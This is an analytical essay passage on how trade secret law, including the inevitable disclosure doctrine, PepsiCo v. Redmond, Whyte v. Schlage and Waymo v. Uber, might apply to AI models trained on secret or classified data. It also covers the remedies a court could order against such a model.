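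Governments face the same choice with classified data. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defence official. Until then, language models in classified systems had read secret documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models on secret data in accredited data centres. The government would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a suitable clearance. Officials planned to test the approach first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

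Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the models would be separate versions made for military use. No public report appears to confirm that the training has begun. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents from a freedom of information lawsuit to describe contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. All four provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information, but that does not show that anyone has trained a model on classified data.

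A separate military version would keep classified material out of the public model's weights, but it would do much less to keep secrets apart within the military. The Decoder mentions surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as possible training data, and an analyst may have permission to read one but not the other. Wutschitz and colleagues' reasoning implies that if a single version learns from both, only people with access to all the data can safely use it. The Pentagon could train more versions or return to retrieval. Retrieval is already part of a business that Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of the AI company Ask Sage, estimated to Fortune (2026) at about $2 billion.

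The trial on unclassified data would be a good opportunity for a twin-model test. Officials could train one model on all the satellite images and another on all but those from a chosen region, then compare the two models' work on other regions. Outside researchers could check the results because none of the images would be secret.

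## What does trade secret law do about someone who cannot forget, and does it fit a model?

An employee who leaves a company can return its documents but not what she remembers of them, and she may use that knowledge at a competitor without meaning to. US judges have disagreed for decades about whether her old employer can keep her out of the new job. Some of their reasoning applies to a research model that has learned the learning-rate rule, but much of it depends on the employee being a person.

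*The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure* (Dogan and Slater, 2023) explains that most US states define a trade secret in nearly the same way. It is confidential information that gives a business an advantage because others don't know it, and that the business makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The learning-rate rule would probably qualify.

### A manager who knew next year's plans

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995 (WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the full opinion). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had annual revenues of more than $500 million. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, whose sports drink Gatorade far outsold PepsiCo's All Sport. He knew PepsiCo's prices and marketing plans for 1995, the markets where it would spend extra to compete with rival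 brands, and a new delivery system it was testing in California.

PepsiCo argued that Redmond could not help relying on its plans when he made decisions about Gatorade, not that Quaker had stolen a drink formula or a list of distributors. Redmond answered that he had promised Quaker not to disclose anyone else's secrets, and that he would consult Quaker's lawyers if a decision might involve PepsiCo's information. He added that the two companies distributed their drinks so differently that PepsiCo's plans would be useless to him.

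The judges thought this missed the point, because Quaker could benefit from PepsiCo's plans without copying them, by anticipating PepsiCo's moves and responding. They compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player joins the other team just before a big game and brings the playbook.

The trial judge had found that Redmond would necessarily rely on the secrets unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". The appeals court agreed, and held that an employer can win by showing that a former employee's new job will inevitably lead him to rely on its secrets. Lawyers call this the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The name is slightly misleading, because Redmond could have harmed PepsiCo without disclosing anything. In the terms used for models, PepsiCo was concerned with influence (whether the secrets would shape Redmond's work) as well as silence (whether he would keep them to himself).

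Redmond's honesty also mattered. After accepting Quaker's offer, he told his superiors that he was still considering it. The trial judge did not trust him to act in good faith, and noted that there was no practical way to check whether he was using the secrets except to take his word for it. The judge's injunction kept Redmond out of the job through May 1995, about five and a half months, and permanently forbade him to use or disclose PepsiCo's secrets.

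The judges did not hold that a similar job at a competitor is enough. In two earlier cases, companies had lost because they could show only that skilled employees had taken their skills elsewhere. Justice Fybel (2002), in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*, lists what courts applying the doctrine have considered:

- how similar the old and new jobs are
- how directly the two employers compete
- what the new employer does to protect the old employer's secrets
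- how honest the employee was, both before taking the job and in court

### What an employee may take along

The inevitable disclosure doctrine concerns what an employee is likely to do in a new job, while misappropriation by memory concerns a secret she remembered and has already used. FindLaw's *The Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2016) explains that a court can forbid any further use of the secret in a memory case, but can forbid the job itself under the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

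Some courts once refused to protect memorised secrets, reasoning that they could not make a man "wipe clean the slate of his memory". Nearly all courts no longer distinguish between remembered and written secrets, so an engineer who memorises the laboratory's formula has no more right to use it elsewhere than one who photographs it.

But she may take her general skill and knowledge with her, even if she acquired them at the laboratory's expense. Courts find it hard to separate general skills from secrets because people learn them together. According to FindLaw, courts are less likely to protect knowledge that competitors also have, that anyone could get from manuals or training, or that the employee had begun to develop before she took the job. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, information is also not ordinarily her old employer's secret if she could not get a job that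 matches her qualifications without using it.

Suppose the engineer never memorised the formula but has learned to pick nearly the same learning rates by feel. The laboratory would say she is using a method unknown to the rest of the industry, the kind of information the PepsiCo judges protected. She would say that choosing learning rates is part of her trade. The answer would depend on details such as how closely her choices follow the formula and whether she could do her job without them.

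### Why some courts reject the doctrine

In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, a California appeals court reached the opposite conclusion on very similar facts. Douglas Whyte sold Schlage's locks to large retailers, including The Home Depot, which accounted for 38% of Schlage's sales. On 3 June 2000 he accepted much the same job at Kwikset, a fierce competitor. Two days later, he attended confidential meetings with The Home Depot on Schlage's behalf. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but had never promised not to work for a competitor.

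Fybel could not distinguish the case from PepsiCo's on the facts, so he rejected the doctrine itself. In his view, it turns a promise to keep secrets into a promise not to compete, which the employee never made and the employer never paid for. California generally refuses to enforce promises not to compete even when employees sign them. Schlage could still have won by proving that Whyte had used its secrets or threatened to. But the appeals court had to read the conflicting evidence in favour of the trial judge's decision, and on that reading Schlage had proved neither.

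Shoemaker (2025), in *How the FTC Ban on Noncompetes Will Impact Use of the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, reports that many courts reject the doctrine for a similar reason. These courts hold that an employer that wants protection from competition by former employees should get it by contract.

Congress also set a limit in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the federal trade secret law. Under the act, a court can forbid threatened misuse of a secret, but it cannot stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions it puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not "merely on the information the person knows". An order like the one against Redmond would therefore have to rest on state law. Dogan and Slater consider the wording clear but report that some courts have ignored it.

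Dogan and Slater mainly criticize inevitable disclosure for its effect on people who never end up in court. An employee who might be sued has to weigh that risk before she accepts a better job, and so does the company that wants to hire her. They cite research that found executives changed jobs less in states that had adopted the doctrine or seemed to have. Judges often mention the doctrine loosely in cases decided on other grounds, which makes it harder for employees to know their legal position. Dogan and Slater want state legislatures to settle the matter.

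*The historical development of the inevitable disclosure doctrine* (Halligan, 2026) defends the doctrine as an old and ordinary use of a court's power to prevent a wrong. In 1902, the court that later decided PepsiCo's case doubted that a glucose manufacturer's former employee could avoid using its secrets, because a competitor had hired him to use them. In 1963, an Ohio court granted an injunction against Donald Wohlgemuth, who was leaving B.F. Goodrich's space-suit department for a company 14 years behind in the technology, although nobody had shown that he had disclosed anything. Halligan, a trade secret lawyer, adds that higher courts routinely overturn orders that are too broad.

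He is less convincing when he plays down Redmond's dishonesty. The appeals judges said they relied on both the inevitability that Redmond would use the trade secrets and the trial judge's distrust of him, so the case is weaker support for keeping an honest employee out of a job.

The two sides also disagree about how many states have adopted the doctrine. Halligan counts at least 17. Dogan and Slater find that only a handful have adopted the strict form, which lets a court block an employee from taking a job even if the employee has neither misused a secret nor promised not to compete. Much of the difference comes from what each side counts as adoption. Dogan and Slater cite a federal judge in Oregon who in 2019 counted 17 states that had adopted the doctrine in some form, five that seemed to have rejected it and 28 that had not decided. Halligan expects more states to adopt it because the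 federal act covers threatened misuse, but that reason is doubtful because the act also protects people taking new jobs.

### Does the comparison with a model hold?

The doctrine grew out of disputes about people, so treating a model as an employee who cannot forget is a proposal, not law. The doctrine also applies only when someone uses a secret without the owner's permission. If a laboratory's research model uses the laboratory's own rule, nobody has a legal claim, even if the work goes to an engineer outside the compartment.

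A closer parallel would be a departing engineer who takes a year of configuration files to a competitor, which trains its own model on them. That model may then choose learning rates by the formula without being told to. Halligan quotes a 1995 decision about a software employee who, the judge thought, would be influenced by his old employer's secrets even if he believed he was keeping them confidential. The comparison with a model works well here because neither the employee nor the model has to intend to use the secrets.

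The PepsiCo case is less useful as support for the idea that a secret affects everything a model does. PepsiCo won because Redmond's new duties at Quaker included the subjects of PepsiCo's plans. If Quaker had hired him to manage payroll, PepsiCo's case would have been much weaker. A model that configures training runs is in Redmond's position, while one that summarises meetings is closer to the payroll manager.

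The biggest difference is that a court could get better evidence about a model than about a person. Nobody could compare Redmond with a version of himself who had never seen PepsiCo's plans, so the judges had to predict his behaviour from his duties and his honesty. With a model, an expert could run the twin-model test described earlier, using a twin trained without the stolen files. If the competitor's model followed the formula far more often than the twin, the owner would have evidence of use and would not have to rely only on what the model had learned.

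Such a test also clarifies the general-skill rule. Whatever the twin can do without the files is general skill, and the owner of the files has no claim to it. With a human employee, a court can only estimate what she would have learned in a different job.

But the competitor would have to hand over its training data and methods, and somebody would have to pay for the second model. Without the test, a court might rely on suspicion. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the law blog Written Description, mentions an empirical study by its author and two colleagues which suggests that judges and jurors more readily find misuse when the defendant used AI to obtain a secret.

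A model is more dangerous than an employee because it can be copied. Redmond could do only one job at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model for different customers, each with the same knowledge. Stopping one copy does not stop the others. If the competitor has published the weights, no court order against the competitor will cover everyone who has downloaded them.

Other differences make a model easier to deal with. Its owner can delete it or restore a copy saved before it learned the secret. A model also has no livelihood to lose. Fybel relied on a person's right to follow a chosen occupation, and most objections to the doctrine concern workers who never agreed to stay out of a job. Taking a model off a task raises none of these objections, so courts could reasonably be stricter with models than with people.

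Some objections remain. Dogan and Slater point out that the case for letting employees change jobs freely is partly economic, because knowledge that moves between companies can help new ones start and grow. Trade secret law also leaves room for competition. If a court shut down a whole model because of one formula, the competitor and its customers would lose everything else the model had learned, most of it lawfully.

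### Can a laboratory lose a secret through its own model?

A secret that its owner treats carelessly stops being a trade secret, so the laboratory has a legal reason to control its own research model. Fybel cites a comment on California's statute that lists restricting access on a need-to-know basis among reasonable efforts to maintain secrecy. Compartments for staff would therefore help the laboratory in court, but much less if anyone could get the rule by asking the research model.

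Schlage had disclosed its price concessions and other terms to The Home Depot, and the court had seen no secrecy agreement between the two companies. Fybel therefore treated none of that information as secret for the purposes of the appeal. A laboratory that lets customers' engineers download configuration files without a confidentiality agreement would similarly risk losing trade secret protection for its learning rates.

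Written Description applies the same reasoning to AI products. If users can extract information with simple prompts, the company has arguably not protected it reasonably, although courts give companies considerable credit for passwords and for terms that restrict users. At the time of the post, OpenEvidence was suing a competitor that it accused of using prompts to extract its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives its model. That dispute is about extracting a secret from a model rather than training a model on one.

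The owner of a trade secret may also lose protection if a model can rediscover the secret. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* notes that anyone may lawfully work out a trade secret independently, and that protection ends once others can readily ascertain the information. Courts have judged ease of discovery by the time, effort and expense a person would need, but Sprankling expects them to start judging it by what AI can do. If any capable model could find the learning-rate rule with 15 small training runs, a competitor could argue that the rule was no longer a trade secret, regardless of what its own model had read.

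### Did the Waymo court treat contamination as irreversible?

Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), a commentary by two members of the law firm Venable, argues that a court has already recognised the problem of knowledge that cannot be removed. According to the commentary, the court in *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute between two developers of self-driving cars, treated the absorption of Waymo's designs into Uber's engineering as irreparable harm.

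The decision in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017) gives this reading little support. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found compelling evidence that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files just before he left Waymo. The files included material on lidar, a laser sensor that helps a car detect its surroundings. Uber later bought his new company for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

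Fortune (2017) reported that Alsup found some of Waymo's intellectual property had "seeped into" Uber's development. But he also wrote that some of Waymo's 121 claimed trade secrets did not qualify, and that few of the 121 had been traced into Uber's technology.

In the passage that Courthouse News quotes, Alsup based his finding of irreparable harm on the danger that Levandowski still had the files and could misuse them at any time. When Alsup wrote that such harm "cannot be unwound after the fact", he meant the harm from future misuse of the files.

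According to CDF Labor Law (2017), he also said that a permanent injunction could remove particular secrets from Uber's technology if a jury later found that Uber had wrongly built them in, and he refused to forbid Uber to use them before the trial. In the meantime, he ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar work. Transport Topics' *Uber Ordered to Return Stolen Waymo Files* adds that Uber had to return the files by the end of May 2017 and give Waymo a log of its communications with Levandowski about lidar.

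The technical half of the commentary's argument doesn't depend on this case. Engineers can compare two circuit boards and redesign the parts that one company copied, but they can't inspect a model's weights this way. The removal methods tested so far often leave much of the knowledge behind. A court that assumed engineers could remove a secret from a model, as Alsup assumed they could with lidar, might order something nobody knows how to do.

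### What a court could order

If the competitor had trained its model on the stolen configuration files, a court would have more options than it has with a person.

| Order | For a former employee | For the competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the secret | She keeps the job but must not apply what she remembers | The company blocks outputs that state or apply the rule |
| Stay away from related work for a limited time | She loses the job, or part of it, for some months | The model does other tasks but configures no training runs |
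| Go back to an earlier state | Impossible | The company returns to a copy saved before training on the files |
| Delete | Impossible | The company destroys the model and all copies |

An order not to use the secret is the mildest of these and the hardest to enforce. A filter on the model's outputs could catch the formula but would probably miss learning rates calculated with it.

Fybel cites the rule that an injunction should last only as long as it takes to remove the commercial advantage gained by misuse. PepsiCo's plans covered a particular year, so their value to a competitor would soon have faded. The learning-rate rule isn't tied to a date, so the court would have to estimate how long the competitor would have needed to find it alone. If 15 small runs would have revealed it in a week, the order should keep the model off training runs for about a week. For an insight that took two years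 of research, a fair period might be closer to two years, which could be longer than the model's useful life.

This kind of order fits a model better than a person because nobody loses a salary and the company can still use the model for everything else. The model's weights will still contain the rule when the period ends, but by then the competitor will have lost its head start.

Deletion is the most far-reaching remedy. The commentary cites *FTC v. Everalbum*, in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, required a company to delete improperly obtained biometric data and the AI models it had trained on that data. The case shows that a US regulator can make a company delete a model because of its training data. But it concerned personal data, so it does not establish that a court would order the same for a trade secret.

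Deleting the model could also be out of proportion to the secret. The PepsiCo judges repeated the principle that an injunction must not go beyond the plaintiff's protectable rights. The commentary cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both older models. Destroying such a model over a one-line formula that saves a tenth of the compute would cost the competitor far more than it had gained, and would remove abilities that did not come from the files.

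Going back to an earlier copy of the model could achieve nearly as much for less money. Suppose the competitor spent $100 million on training and added the stolen files only in the last tenth of the run. If it had saved a copy just before then, it could delete all later versions and repeat the last tenth without the files for about $10 million. If it had put the files into a separate adapter, it could delete the adapter and keep the general model unchanged. But if the files had been mixed into the data from the start, no clean copy would exist, and the court would have to choose between full retraining and a weaker order.

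Whichever order it chose, the court would also have to ask how the competitor had used the model's output. If the competitor had trained a second model on configuration files generated by the first, the second could have learned the rule too, and deleting the first model would not remove the rule from the second.
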